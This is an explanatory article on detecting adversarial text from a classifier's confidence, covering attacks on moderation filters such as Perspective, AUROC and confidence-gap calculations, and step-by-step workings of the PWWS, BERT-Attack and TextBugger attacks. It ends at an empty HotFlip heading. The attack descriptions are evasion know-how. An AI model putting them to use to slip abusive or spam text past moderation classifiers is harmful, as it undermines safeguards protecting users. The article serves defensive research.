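# Detecting adversarial text from a classifier's confidence

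## Text classifiers, confidence and adversarial text

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Examples include spam filters and the moderation tools that screen online comments for abuse. Most classifiers compute a probability for each label and output the most probable label. The probability of that label is the classifier's *confidence*.

Someone who wants to get a text past such a filter can edit it, for example by misspelling a word or swapping in a synonym, until the classifier changes its label but readers still understand the same thing. Researchers call the edited text an adversarial example. Classifiers are often less confident in their labels for adversarial examples than for *clean inputs*, meaning texts that no attacker has edited. One simple defence is therefore a confidence detector, which flags every input whose confidence falls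 below some threshold. How well it works depends on how much confidence differs between adversarial examples and clean inputs, and on whether attackers try to keep the confidence high.

### From a comment to a confidence value

In February 2017, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues submitted the comment "It's stupid and wrong" to Perspective, a moderation tool from Google and its affiliate Jigsaw. Perspective gave it a toxicity score of 89%, as reported in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017). "Toxic" has a fairly settled meaning in this field. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines it as anything so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would make someone want to leave a conversation.

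In a modern classifier, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the network turns each token into a list of numbers. Common words usually remain one token, but the tokenizer splits strings missing from the vocabulary into several. *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) studied typing errors in BERT, a language model that many classifiers build on, and found that the typo "inspird" became "ins", "pi" and "rd", which gives the network an input that has nothing in common with "inspire". Newer and larger models have the same weakness. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) shows that "young" is a single token, but the misspelling "youneg" becomes "you" followed by "neg". An edit that a reader barely notices can therefore greatly change what the classifier receives.

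From the tokens the network computes one raw score for each label, called a logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 100%. With $K$ labels and logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of label $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

The predicted label is the one with the largest $p_k$, and the confidence is that largest value, also called the maximum softmax probability. Suppose the logits for our comment are 2.1 for "toxic" and 0 for "not toxic". (Perspective's real logits are not public; these are chosen to reproduce its score.) Then $\exp(2.1)$ is about 8.17, $\exp(0)$ is 1, and the probability of "toxic" is 8.17 / 9.17, or 89%. Logits of 5.1 and 3 would give the same result, since the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. With two labels, the confidence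 is always at least 50%, because the two probabilities add up to 100%.

A toxicity score differs from the classifier's confidence in its label. Borkan and colleagues point out that moderation tools often return only the score, so that each platform can choose its own cut-off. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) interprets a Perspective score of 0.7 as a prediction that seven in ten readers would find the comment toxic. With a cut-off of 50%, a score of 89% gives the label "toxic" with 89% confidence, while a score of 17% gives the label "not toxic" with 83% confidence.

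A confidence of 89% also doesn't guarantee that the classifier is right 89% of the time. A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that out of 100 predictions made at 80% confidence, 80 are correct. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the networks of their day were poorly calibrated and tended to be overconfident. A confidence detector can still work with such a classifier because it needs only the order of the confidence values. If every clean input got 99% confidence and every adversarial example got 97%, a threshold of 98% would separate them perfectly, even if both figures were far too high.

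### What counts as an adversarial example

Hosseini and colleagues swapped two letters in "stupid" and submitted "It's stuipd and wrong". The toxicity score fell from 89% to 17%, although readers can still recognize the insult.

Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, write the definition down as two conditions. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ the original text and $x^*$ the edited one. Then $x^*$ is an adversarial example if

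$$f(x^*) \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad C_i(x, x^*) = 1 \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, n$$

where each $C_i$ is a yes-or-no test that the edit has to pass, such as keeping the meaning. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, compare the new label with the true label instead of the old prediction. The two versions coincide whenever the classifier had the original right, and attack studies normally start from texts of that sort. An attack that does flip the label is a *successful* attack. Detection studies usually count only these, for the sensible reason that a misspelled insult which the filter still labels toxic has done no harm.

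"Stuipd" is a character-level edit, which changes letters, spaces or symbols inside a word. A word-level attack replaces whole words, and might change the same comment to "It's foolish and wrong". The attacker has to try the new wording to find out whether it gets past a given filter. Sometimes a very small change is enough. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) reports a BERT sentiment classifier that correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but switched to positive when "film" became "films".

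The constraints matter more in this definition than the label change. An attacker can alter an image's pixels imperceptibly, but two different strings of text are always visibly different, so the definition has to specify which differences are acceptable. Morris and colleagues group the possible constraints into those on meaning, grammar, overlap (how many characters may change) and suspicion (whether a reader would guess that someone had tampered with the text). They then asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the edits made by two well-known synonym-swapping attacks preserved meaning. The average ratings were 3.28 and 2.70, below the researchers' threshold of 4. One of the attacks had changed the description of a film from "riveting" to "baffling". When the researchers tightened that attack's constraints to match what people accept, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

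This matters for every detection result built on such attacks, because some of the texts counted as adversarial will have changed in meaning, and the new label for those may be correct.

Chen and colleagues base their constraints on what the attacker wants. A person posting abuse wants the post to get past the classifier and readers to understand it, and "foo lish" achieves both even though it looks odd. They therefore require adversarial text to keep its meaning, and treat grammar and inconspicuousness as secondary. That seems right for moderation, but less obviously right for spam and fake news, where, as they acknowledge, fluent text works better on its victims.

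### What the attacker can see

How an attacker finds the right edit depends on what information they can get from the classifier. With full access to the model, called white-box access, the attacker can compute gradients, which measure how strongly the classifier's error would respond to a small change in each token and so indicate which tokens to edit. Sun and colleagues found that a single typo in the word with the largest gradient cut BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences from 92.9% to 69.0%. A typo in a random word left it at 86.1%, and one in the word with the smallest gradient left it at 91.7%.

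An attacker without access to the model's internals is in the black-box case, but may still see the probabilities. The attacker can then find the important words by changing a word, submitting the text and seeing how the probabilities change. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) explains that such *score-based* attacks usually find the words that most affect the confidence, then replace them with similar words until the label flips. Hosseini and colleagues did this by hand. A *decision-based* attacker sees only the outcome, such as whether a post was accepted or removed, and has a harder job because nearly all failed attempts look alike. *Learning to Attack* (2020) adds a fourth category, the blind attacker, who sees nothing, and notes that score-based and decision-based methods normally need thousands of queries to reach a high success rate. NIST's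 *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the American standards institute's taxonomy of attacks, still separates white-box from black-box evasion.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) argued that most deployed systems reveal neither gradients nor probabilities, and Chen and colleagues make the same argument about hate-speech filters. Perspective is an exception, since its demonstration page showed the score to anyone who typed in a phrase. This difference matters for a confidence detector because an attacker who can read the probabilities can see the number the detector uses to flag adversarial text.

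### Rejecting a text or labelling it correctly

There are two ways to defend against "stuipd". A robust classifier still labels the edited comment "toxic", while a detector declines to label it and hands it to someone else. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) defines both defenses formally, using a measure of distance between inputs and a limit $\epsilon$ on how far the attacker may move an input. A classifier is robust on an input $x$ with true label $y$ if it outputs $y$ for $x$ and for everything within distance $\epsilon$ of it. A detector can also output $\bot$, meaning "rejected". It is robust on $x$ if it outputs $y$ for the unedited $x$ and either $y$ or $\bot$ for every edited version within distance $\epsilon$.

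Without the clause about the unedited input, a filter that rejected everything would meet the definition perfectly. False alarms matter in practice because somebody has to deal with the rejected texts, so this kind of filter suits places that have people to do that. According to Hosseini and colleagues, *The New York Times* was planning in 2017 to run all its reader comments through Perspective, which would flag abusive ones for human moderators.

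Detection is also attractive in practice because it leaves the model unchanged and, as Yin and colleagues stress, operates only when a text comes in. Adversarial training, the best-known way to make a classifier robust, instead requires generating attacks and training the model on them with the correct labels. Tramèr disputes the prevailing view among researchers that detection is the easier problem. His standard is also far stricter than the one in most studies of adversarial text, because it covers every possible edit within the limit, whereas an experiment covers only the edits that a particular attack program found.

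### The origin of the confidence baseline

The use of confidence as a warning sign predates its use against adversarial text and goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016). They tested whether the maximum softmax probability could reveal a classifier's ordinary mistakes in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, which became a conference paper in 2017. They ran trained classifiers on test data and compared the confidence of correct and wrong predictions. They used AUROC as the measure, which here is the chance that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than a random wrong one. Guessing gives 50%.

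For a simple classifier that misclassified 11.9% of IMDB film reviews, the AUROC was 82%. On three news-topic tasks, it was between 89% and 91%. The classifier's confidence could also be used to detect kinds of text it had not been trained on, with an AUROC of 95% when product reviews were mixed in with the film reviews.

Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the ranking of confidence scores was informative, but the values themselves were misleading. Wrong predictions on the film reviews had a mean confidence of 74%, and a classifier for handwritten digits had a mean confidence of 91% on random noise. They attributed these high values to the exponential in the softmax formula, because a small rise in one logit can change the probabilities a lot.

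*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the method as a general-purpose baseline that is hard to beat. But the 2016 experiments covered only ordinary classification errors and unfamiliar material, and a footnote left adversarial examples to separate work. Chen, Wang and Ji (2023) applied the method to adversarial text in *Making Pre-trained Language Models both Task-solvers and Self-calibrators*. They reasoned that an attack adds noise to a text, which moves it away from the classifier's training data and should lower the confidence. They therefore treated an input as adversarial when its confidence fell below a threshold. Their classifier was T5, a language model that handles every task as text. It received the words "It was", a blank and then the comment, and filled the blank with "benign" or "toxic".

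A moderation or spam filter already computes a confidence when it assigns a label, so using that confidence to flag adversarial text requires no extra model or forward pass. It also requires no retraining, an advantage of the baseline that *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) had already noted for images.

The Perspective phrases give some reason to doubt that low confidence would reveal an attack. Hosseini and colleagues list nine comments with their scores before and after editing. With a cut-off at 50%, all nine edits flip the label, yet the average confidence hardly changes, from about 85% for the originals to 86% for the edited versions. Changing "stupid" to "stuipd" lowers it from 89% to 83%, but another comment, in which "stupid" became "st.upid", went from 86% confidence in the right label to 98% in the wrong one. Flagging comments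 with confidence below 85% would have caught four of the nine edited versions, but also four of the nine originals. These phrases were hand-picked for demonstration, and the researchers were trying to push the toxicity score as low as that of harmless text, whereas many attack programs stop as soon as the label flips.

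## How AUROC and the confidence gap are computed and read

On the nine Perspective comments, a threshold of 85% flagged four edited versions and four originals. A different threshold would have given different counts, so researchers usually report two measures that don't depend on a threshold. AUROC measures how often a clean input has higher confidence than an adversarial example, and the confidence gap is the average confidence on clean inputs minus the average on adversarial examples.

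### The two formulas

Suppose a test set contains $m$ clean inputs with confidences $c_1, \dots, c_m$ and $n$ adversarial examples with confidences $a_1, \dots, a_n$. To compute AUROC, compare every clean input with every adversarial example and count the pairs in which the clean input has the higher confidence. A tie counts as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{mn} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left( \mathbf{1}[c_i > a_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = a_j] \right)$$

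The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The confidence gap, which Chen and colleagues write as ΔConf, is the difference between the two averages in percentage points:

$$\Delta\text{Conf} = 100 \times \left( \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j \right)$$

If a classifier's confidence is 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 on four clean inputs, and 0.92, 0.70 and 0.58 on three adversarial examples, there are 12 pairs of one clean input and one adversarial example. The clean inputs at 0.99 and 0.95 have higher confidence than all three adversarial examples, the one at 0.90 has higher confidence than two, and the one at 0.60 has higher confidence than one. The clean input therefore has the higher confidence in nine of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. The average confidence is 0.860 on the clean inputs and 0.733 on the adversarial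 examples, so the confidence gap is 12.7 points.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". As the threshold rises from zero, the curve plots the share of adversarial examples that the detector flags (vertical axis) against the share of clean inputs that it flags (horizontal axis). In the example, the curve moves up by a third whenever the threshold passes an adversarial example and right by a quarter whenever it passes a clean input. At each move right, the curve's height is the share of adversarial examples with lower confidence than that clean input. The four heights are 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1, so the area is a quarter of their sum, or 75%. This matches the result from counting pairs because the two calculations are equivalent.

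### What temperature scaling does to each measure

Temperature scaling is the most common way to correct an overconfident classifier. It divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme.

With two labels, the new confidence depends only on the old one and the temperature. A confidence of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. A temperature of 2 replaces the odds with their square root, 3 to 1, which is a confidence of 0.75. The clean confidences in the example become 0.909, 0.813, 0.750 and 0.551, and the adversarial ones become 0.772, 0.604 and 0.540. Nine of the 12 pairs are still in the right order, so the AUROC remains 75%, but the gap shrinks to 11.7 points.

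The AUROC had to stay the same. Let $\Delta \geq 0$ be the difference between the two logits, larger minus smaller. As Rabanser and Papernot (2025) note in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, the confidence at temperature $T$ is then

$$s_T = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

For any fixed $T > 0$, this value rises strictly with $\Delta$. One input therefore has higher confidence than another exactly when its $\Delta$ is larger, and two inputs tie exactly when their $\Delta$ is equal. Since neither condition involves $T$, changing the temperature doesn't affect any comparison in the AUROC formula, so the AUROC stays the same. *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses the same property of two-label classifiers in a proof about prediction sets. This property also explains why temperature scaling left the AUROC unchanged for all five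 attacks in Chen and colleagues' two-label experiment, even though it narrowed every gap.

Unlike AUROC, the confidence gap changes with temperature. Every confidence approaches 50% at very high temperatures and 100% at very low ones, so the gap shrinks toward zero at both extremes. In the example, the gap is 8.8 points at a temperature of 0.5. Depending on the temperature, the same classifier with the same 75% AUROC could have a gap anywhere from almost zero to about 13 points.

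With three or more labels the proof breaks down, because the confidence then depends on several differences at once. If $\Delta_j$ is the distance from the top logit down to the logit of label $j$, the confidence is

$$s_T = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j} e^{-\Delta_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over all labels except the predicted one. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three labels in which two inputs swap places. The first has logits of −2, −3 and −3, and its confidence falls from 57.6% at temperature 1 to 41.1% at temperature 3. The second falls only from 51.2% to 42.8%. Logits of 0, −0.1 and −3 produce these last two figures and show the reason. The second input has one close rival, which was already almost as probable as the winner and has little left to gain, while the first has two rivals at a middling distance, and both gain a lot. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that such swaps can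 improve the ranking slightly, but that the effect is inherently limited.

Rounding can change the AUROC even with two labels. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) states that, in general, any strictly increasing rescaling preserves AUROC, while a rescaling that maps different values to the same value can change it by creating ties. If a service returns whole percentages, 99.6% and 99.9% both become 100%, and a correctly ordered pair with those scores counts as half instead of one.

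### What a wide gap is good for

Chen and colleagues report the gap because a detector needs a threshold, and AUROC doesn't show how hard it is to choose one. Suppose all clean inputs have confidences between 99.0% and 99.9%, and all adversarial examples between 98.0% and 98.8%. The AUROC is 100%, and a threshold of 98.9% separates the groups completely, but a threshold of 98% catches no adversarial examples, and one of 99.5% flags a large share of the clean inputs. If the clean inputs were all above 90% and the adversarial examples all below 80%, the AUROC would still be 100%, but any threshold between 80% and 90% would separate them.

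This is a serious problem for someone who picks a round number by hand, but much less serious for someone who sets the threshold from data, by collecting the confidences of known clean inputs and taking the value that only 5% of them fall below. That procedure doesn't use the width of the gap. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) used it for detectors of AI-written text, which also need a threshold. The target was to flag 1% of human-written documents, and the detectors flagged 1.1% of held-out ones in one collection and 0.9% in the other. Under suitable conditions, a threshold set this way comes with a guarantee on the false positive rate.

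A wider gap also doesn't necessarily mean a better ranking. Chen and colleagues measured both quantities for a related task, telling a classifier's correct predictions from its wrong ones. On tweets with implied rather than open hate speech, the classifier's ordinary confidence had an AUROC of 65.99% and a gap of 3.63 points. Their method, LM-TOAST, which trains the model to judge whether its label is right, had the same AUROC but a gap of 17.29 points. Part of that difference may come from the scale. The ordinary confidence of a two-label classifier can't go below 50%, but LM-TOAST uses the probability that the model answers "True" when asked about its own prediction, which can range from 0% to 100%.

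The two measures can even give opposite results. On HANS, a set of artificial sentence pairs for testing whether a model relies on superficial cues, ordinary confidence had an AUROC of 51.14% and a gap of 2.59 points. After temperature scaling, the reported AUROC was the same, but the gap was −1.87 points, so wrong predictions now had the higher average confidence. When the ranking is close to chance, a few extreme values can change the sign of the gap. AUROC is therefore safer for comparing detectors, and the gap is most informative when the detectors' confidences share a scale.

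### From AUROC to a working alarm

The share of attacks a detector catches, called the detection rate or true positive rate, depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept. AUROC alone doesn't determine this share, so an AUROC of 75% doesn't mean that the detector catches 75% of attacks. Estimating the detection rate from AUROC requires an assumption about how the confidences are distributed.

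The usual simple choice is to assume that both groups follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same spread $\sigma$. Let $d$ be the distance between the two means divided by $\sigma$, in other words the confidence gap measured in units of the spread. The difference between a random clean confidence and a random adversarial one then also follows a normal distribution, with mean $d\sigma$ and spread $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so that

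$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{detection rate} = \Phi\!\left(d + \Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\alpha$ is the false positive rate. An AUROC of 75% corresponds to $d = 0.95$. At a false positive rate of 5%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.05)$ is −1.645, so the detection rate is $\Phi(-0.69)$, or about 24%. An AUROC of 88% corresponds to $d = 1.66$ and a detection rate of about 51%. Under the same assumption, a detector that flags 95% of the attacks would also flag about 76% of clean inputs at an AUROC of 75%, and about 49% at an AUROC of 88%.

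Real confidences are not normally distributed, since they cannot exceed 100% and many are close to it. But AUROC and detection rates depend only on the order of the values, so the two groups only need to become bell curves of equal spread after some strictly increasing rescaling, such as taking the logarithm of the odds. This weaker assumption can also fail.

The formula above can be badly wrong. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), whose *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* provides a widely used set of attacked texts, tested two detectors on a BERT news classifier under PWWS, an attack that swaps in synonyms. One detector, which looks for rare words, had an AUROC of 90.8%. The other, which models the classifier's internal features, had an AUROC of 92.0%. At a false positive rate of 10%, the formula predicts detection rates of 72% and 76%. The measured rates were 91.0%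 and 70.4%, so the rare-word detector caught far more attacks despite its lower AUROC.

Shill and Nandi found a similar reversal within a single detector. When they ran AI-written texts through a paraphrasing program, the AUROC of a detector called Binoculars rose from 85.4% to 93.5%, but its detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell from 74% to 68%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use because they flag half of all clean inputs. Some studies therefore measure only the part of the curve with low false positive rates. *Non-Parametric Machine Text Detection via Multi-View Gaussian Processes* (2026) reports the area up to a false positive rate of 1%, because the full AUROC was too close to its maximum to show differences between detectors. The figures of 24% and 51% are therefore rough estimates of the detection rate, and a measured rate should replace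 them wherever a study reports one.

### How many alarms are real

Even a measured detection rate doesn't show what share of alarms are real, because that also depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are successful attacks, and the detector flags 5% of the 9,900 clean ones, or 495 false alarms. With an AUROC of 75%, it also flags about 24 attacks, so only about 5% of its alarms are real. With an AUROC of 88%, it flags about 51 attacks, and about 9% of its alarms are real. The table below repeats the calculation for other false positive rates, still under the assumption of normal distributions with equal spread.

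| False positive rate | False alarms | Attacks caught (AUROC 75%) | Real alarms (AUROC 75%) | Attacks caught (AUROC 88%) | Real alarms (AUROC 88%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 8 | 8% | 25 | 20% |
| 5% | 495 | 24 | 5% | 51 | 9% |
| 10% | 990 | 37 | 4% | 65 | 6% |

One in 20 flagged messages is an attack, compared with one in 100 messages picked at random. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens to a flagged message. A moderator who reads 20 messages to find one attack may consider the work worthwhile, but automatic deletion would remove 19 legitimate messages for every attack.

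Precision is the share of alarms that are real. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector with an AUROC of 75% would have a precision of about 83% on a test set with equal numbers of adversarial and clean inputs, compared with 5% on the platform. Its AUROC and detection rate are the same in both cases.

Yoo and colleagues fix the false positive rate at 10%. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) follow them in *RTD-Guard*, calling this a low false-alarm constraint. On the platform above, a detector that caught all 100 attacks at that rate would still raise 990 false alarms, and only 9% of its alarms would be real. Yoo and colleagues write that the standard should rise as the field develops. They also mistakenly define the true positive rate as the share of flagged texts that are adversarial, which is precision. However, their F1 scores, which combine precision and detection rate, match the usual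 definition.

Measures built on precision do reflect how rare attacks are, which makes them hard to compare between studies. AUPR, for example, is the area under a curve of precision against detection rate. According to *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019), a detector that guesses has an AUPR equal to the share of positives in the test set, so guessing would score 50% on a balanced test set and 1% on the platform. Hendrycks and Gimpel printed the guessing value next to each AUPR for this reason. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) looked for unfamiliar objects in images pixel by pixel. Every method had a low AUPR because such pixels were rare, though all did much better than chance.

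### How the test set moves the numbers

Two studies can test the same detector against the same attack and get different results because they built their test sets differently. Yoo and colleagues describe two common designs. In Scenario 1, researchers draw two separate groups of texts from the test data. They attack the texts in the first group that the classifier labels correctly, and the successful attacks become the adversarial examples. The whole second group serves as the clean inputs. Scenario 2 uses only one group. The adversarial examples are made in the same way, but the clean inputs are that group's unedited texts, so the test set also contains the original of each adversarial example.

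That pairing hardly affects AUROC, which compares each adversarial example with every clean input. With 1,000 of each there are a million pairs, and only 1,000 of them match an adversarial example with its own original, so those pairs can move the AUROC by at most 0.1 points. Consistent with this, the AUROCs of Yoo and colleagues' own detector on a BERT classifier of film reviews differed between the two scenarios by no more than 0.1 points for any of the four attacks. Keeping only the originals of successful attacks could affect AUROC more, because it would leave out the texts that resisted the attack, which probably include many of the classifier's most confident predictions.

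The balance between the two classes has a larger effect, though only on some measures. Researchers can choose the balance in Scenario 1, where Yoo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers, but in Scenario 2 it depends on how often the attack succeeds. One of their attacks, the synonym-swapping program that Morris and colleagues had tightened to match what human readers accept, succeeded on only 11% of the film reviews, which left about one adversarial example for every nine clean inputs. The detector's AUROC barely changed, from 98.7% to 98.6%, but its F1 score fell from 95.0% to 73.7%.

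Both scenarios keep clean inputs that the classifier mislabels. This puts a confidence detector at a disadvantage, because such errors tend to have low confidence and look like attacks. If the clean input at 0.60 in the earlier example was an error and the researchers dropped it, eight of nine pairs would be in the right order. The AUROC would rise from 75% to 89% and the gap from 12.7 to 21.3 points, with no change to the detector. In general, if a share $e$ of the clean inputs are errors,

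$$\text{AUROC} = (1 - e) \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + e \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

where the two terms on the right compare the adversarial examples with the correctly labelled and the mislabelled clean inputs. For a classifier with 8% errors, values of 80% and 50% would combine to 77.6%. Keeping the errors is the more realistic choice, since a working filter doesn't know which of its labels are wrong.

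Counting only successful attacks can also raise the AUROC. This is the usual practice, and Chen and colleagues followed it, using 1,000 successful attacks from each attack program. When Yoo and colleagues included failed attempts, the AUROC fell sharply for attacks that often fail and changed little for those that nearly always succeed. They point out that some failed attempts are almost identical to clean text, so missing them isn't necessarily a fault in the detector. But failed attempts can still do harm when a company uses a classifier to summarize customer opinion, because a manipulated review distorts the summary even if its label didn't flip.

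The clean inputs usually come unaltered from a standard dataset, while the adversarial examples have all been through an attack program. Shill and Nandi show how this difference can distort results for detectors of AI-written text. They inserted invisible characters into documents and scored them with a detector based on how predictable the words are. When they edited only the AI-written documents, the AUROC rose from 75.2% to 99.6%, mostly because the detector was picking up the editing. When they edited the human-written documents as well, the AUROC was 57.6%, and a threshold meant to flag 1% of human-written documents flagged 98% of them. Users of a comment forum make accidental typing errors that can also lower a classifier's confidence, so a test with tidy clean text may underestimate the false alarms that a confidence detector would raise there.

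## How the five attacks change a text

The adversarial examples in a detector's test set come from attack programs, so what the detector has to recognize depends on how those programs work. Chen, Wang and Ji tested their confidence detector against five: PWWS, BERT-Attack, TextBugger, HotFlip and ROCKET. Each program edits the text and checks the classifier's response until the label changes or the program reaches a limit. The programs differ in what they need from the classifier and in where their edits come from.

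### PWWS

PWWS ("probability weighted word saliency") replaces words with synonyms, using the classifier's probabilities but not its internals. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*.

Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label $y$ for the text $x$. For each word, PWWS looks up synonyms in WordNet, a large lexical database of English, and tries them one at a time in the original text. It keeps the synonym that lowers the probability of the correct label the most. If $x_i^*$ is the text with the best synonym in position $i$, the drop is

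$$\Delta P_i^* = P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x_i^*)$$

PWWS also measures how much the classifier relies on the original word. It replaces the word with a marker for "unknown word", which gives a text $\hat{x}_i$, and calls the resulting drop the word's saliency:

$$S_i = P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid \hat{x}_i)$$

The order of the replacements depends on the product of the two, after a softmax has turned the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1:

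$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}} \times \Delta P_i^*$$

PWWS makes the replacement with the highest $H_i$, checks the label, makes the next one, and stops as soon as the label changes.

Suppose that in the review "A dull and forgettable film", the words "dull", "forgettable" and "film" have saliencies of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02. Their best synonyms lower the probability of "negative" by 0.10, 0.25 and 0.05. If we count only these three words, their weights are 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29. Multiplying each weight by the drop in probability gives 0.039, 0.080 and 0.015, so PWWS replaces "forgettable" first. The classifier relies more on "dull", but replacing it with a synonym lowers the probability less.

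Despite the method's name, the saliency has limited influence on the order. Each saliency in a text is the same number minus a probability, so any two differ by at most 1, and the largest weight is at most $e$ (about 2.7) times the smallest. The effects of the synonyms can differ by a much larger factor, so they usually determine the order.

The ordering helps PWWS lower accuracy further while replacing fewer words. On a small neural network that classified IMDB film reviews, PWWS cut accuracy from 86.55% to 5.50% by replacing 3.8% of the words. When Ren and colleagues used the same synonyms but ordered the words by saliency alone, the attack replaced 14.4% of the words and cut accuracy to 9.64%. PWWS was much weaker on news articles with four possible topics, where accuracy stayed above 56%.

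Names, places and numbers rarely have synonyms, so PWWS replaces each with another item of the same type, choosing the most frequent one that never appears in texts with the correct label. In one example from Ren and colleagues, a reviewer had rated a film "1/10", and PWWS made the classifier call the review positive, with 89.77% confidence, by changing a number in that rating to 7. Ren and colleagues describe the change in meaning from such substitutions as slight, but this example suggests otherwise, because the rating directly states the opinion that the classifier is supposed to detect.

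### BERT-Attack

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gets its replacement words from BERT, which learned in training to fill in missing words from context. Unlike a synonym dictionary, BERT takes account of the sentence around a word. One copy of BERT suggests the replacements, and another, trained as a classifier, is the target.

The program first ranks the words by importance. It hides each word in turn behind a mask and records how far the logit of the correct label falls. If $o_y(S)$ is that logit for the full text $S$, and $S_{\backslash i}$ is the text with word $i$ masked, the importance is

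$$I_i = o_y(S) - o_y(S_{\backslash i})$$

This is close to saliency in PWWS, but uses logits instead of probabilities. The program then considers only the highest-ranked words, to keep the number of changes small.

The program finds candidates by giving BERT the text with nothing masked and taking the words with the highest predicted probability at each position. Li, Ma and colleagues explain this choice with the sentence "I like the cat". If the program masked "cat", BERT could just as well predict "dog", because nothing in the other words rules it out. When the original word is visible, the predictions tend to stay closer to it. Leaving the text unmasked also means that a single pass through BERT provides candidates for every position. When the tokenizer has split a word into fragments, the program combines predicted fragments into whole words and keeps the combinations that BERT scores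 as most plausible.

BERT doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms, because "good" and "bad" fit equally well into most sentences. For sentiment tasks, the program therefore uses a dictionary to remove known antonyms. It tries the remaining candidates for the most important word and stops if one of them flips the label. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's logit the most and moves on to the next word.

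The attack reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 90.9% to 11.4%. The reviews averaged 215 words, and the attack changed 4.4% of the words and needed 454 queries per review. Ranking the words by importance made the attack much more effective. On a task with pairs of sentences, accuracy fell to 7.9% when the attack began with the most important words, 20.2% when it took them in random order, and 27.2% when it began with the least important.

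### TextBugger

*TEXTBUGGER* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) combines misspellings with word swaps in one program, which has a white-box and a black-box version. The white-box version ranks words by the gradient of the correct label's probability.

The black-box version starts with whole sentences, because most sentences in a review or comment only describe facts and a few carry the opinion. It submits each sentence separately, drops those whose label differs from that of the full text, and sorts the rest by the classifier's confidence. Within each sentence it then deletes one word at a time. If $F_y$ is the probability of the correct label, the importance of word $j$ in a sentence of $m$ words is

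$$C_j = F_y(w_1, \dots, w_m) - F_y(w_1, \dots, w_{j-1}, w_{j+1}, \dots, w_m)$$

For each important word, TextBugger generates five edited versions. With "foolish", it inserts a space ("f oolish"), deletes a letter ("folish"), swaps two neighbouring letters ("fooilsh") or replaces a letter with a character that looks similar or is nearby on the keyboard ("fo0lish"). The fifth version replaces the whole word with one, such as "silly", whose entry in a standard set of word vectors is similar. TextBugger keeps the version that lowers the correct label's probability the most. After each edit, it uses a separate model to measure how similar the new text is in meaning to the original. The attack fails if the similarity falls too low, and succeeds if the label has changed and the similarity is still high enough. Otherwise, TextBugger edits the next word.

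Misspellings were especially effective against the classifiers of the time, many of which had a fixed dictionary of whole words. Such a classifier represents every string outside its dictionary with the same "unknown" entry, so misspelling a word has the same effect as blanking it out. BERT's tokenizer instead breaks the misspelled word into fragments, which preserves some of the original word.

On IMDB reviews, TextBugger succeeded 100% of the time against the sentiment services of Amazon and Microsoft and 70.1% of the time against Google's. On toxic comments, it succeeded against Perspective 60.1% of the time and changed 5.6% of the words. On every toxicity classifier that Li, Ji and colleagues attacked through its public interface, TextBugger most often replaced single characters and least often replaced whole words, so it is mainly a character-level attack on toxic text.

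### HotFlip

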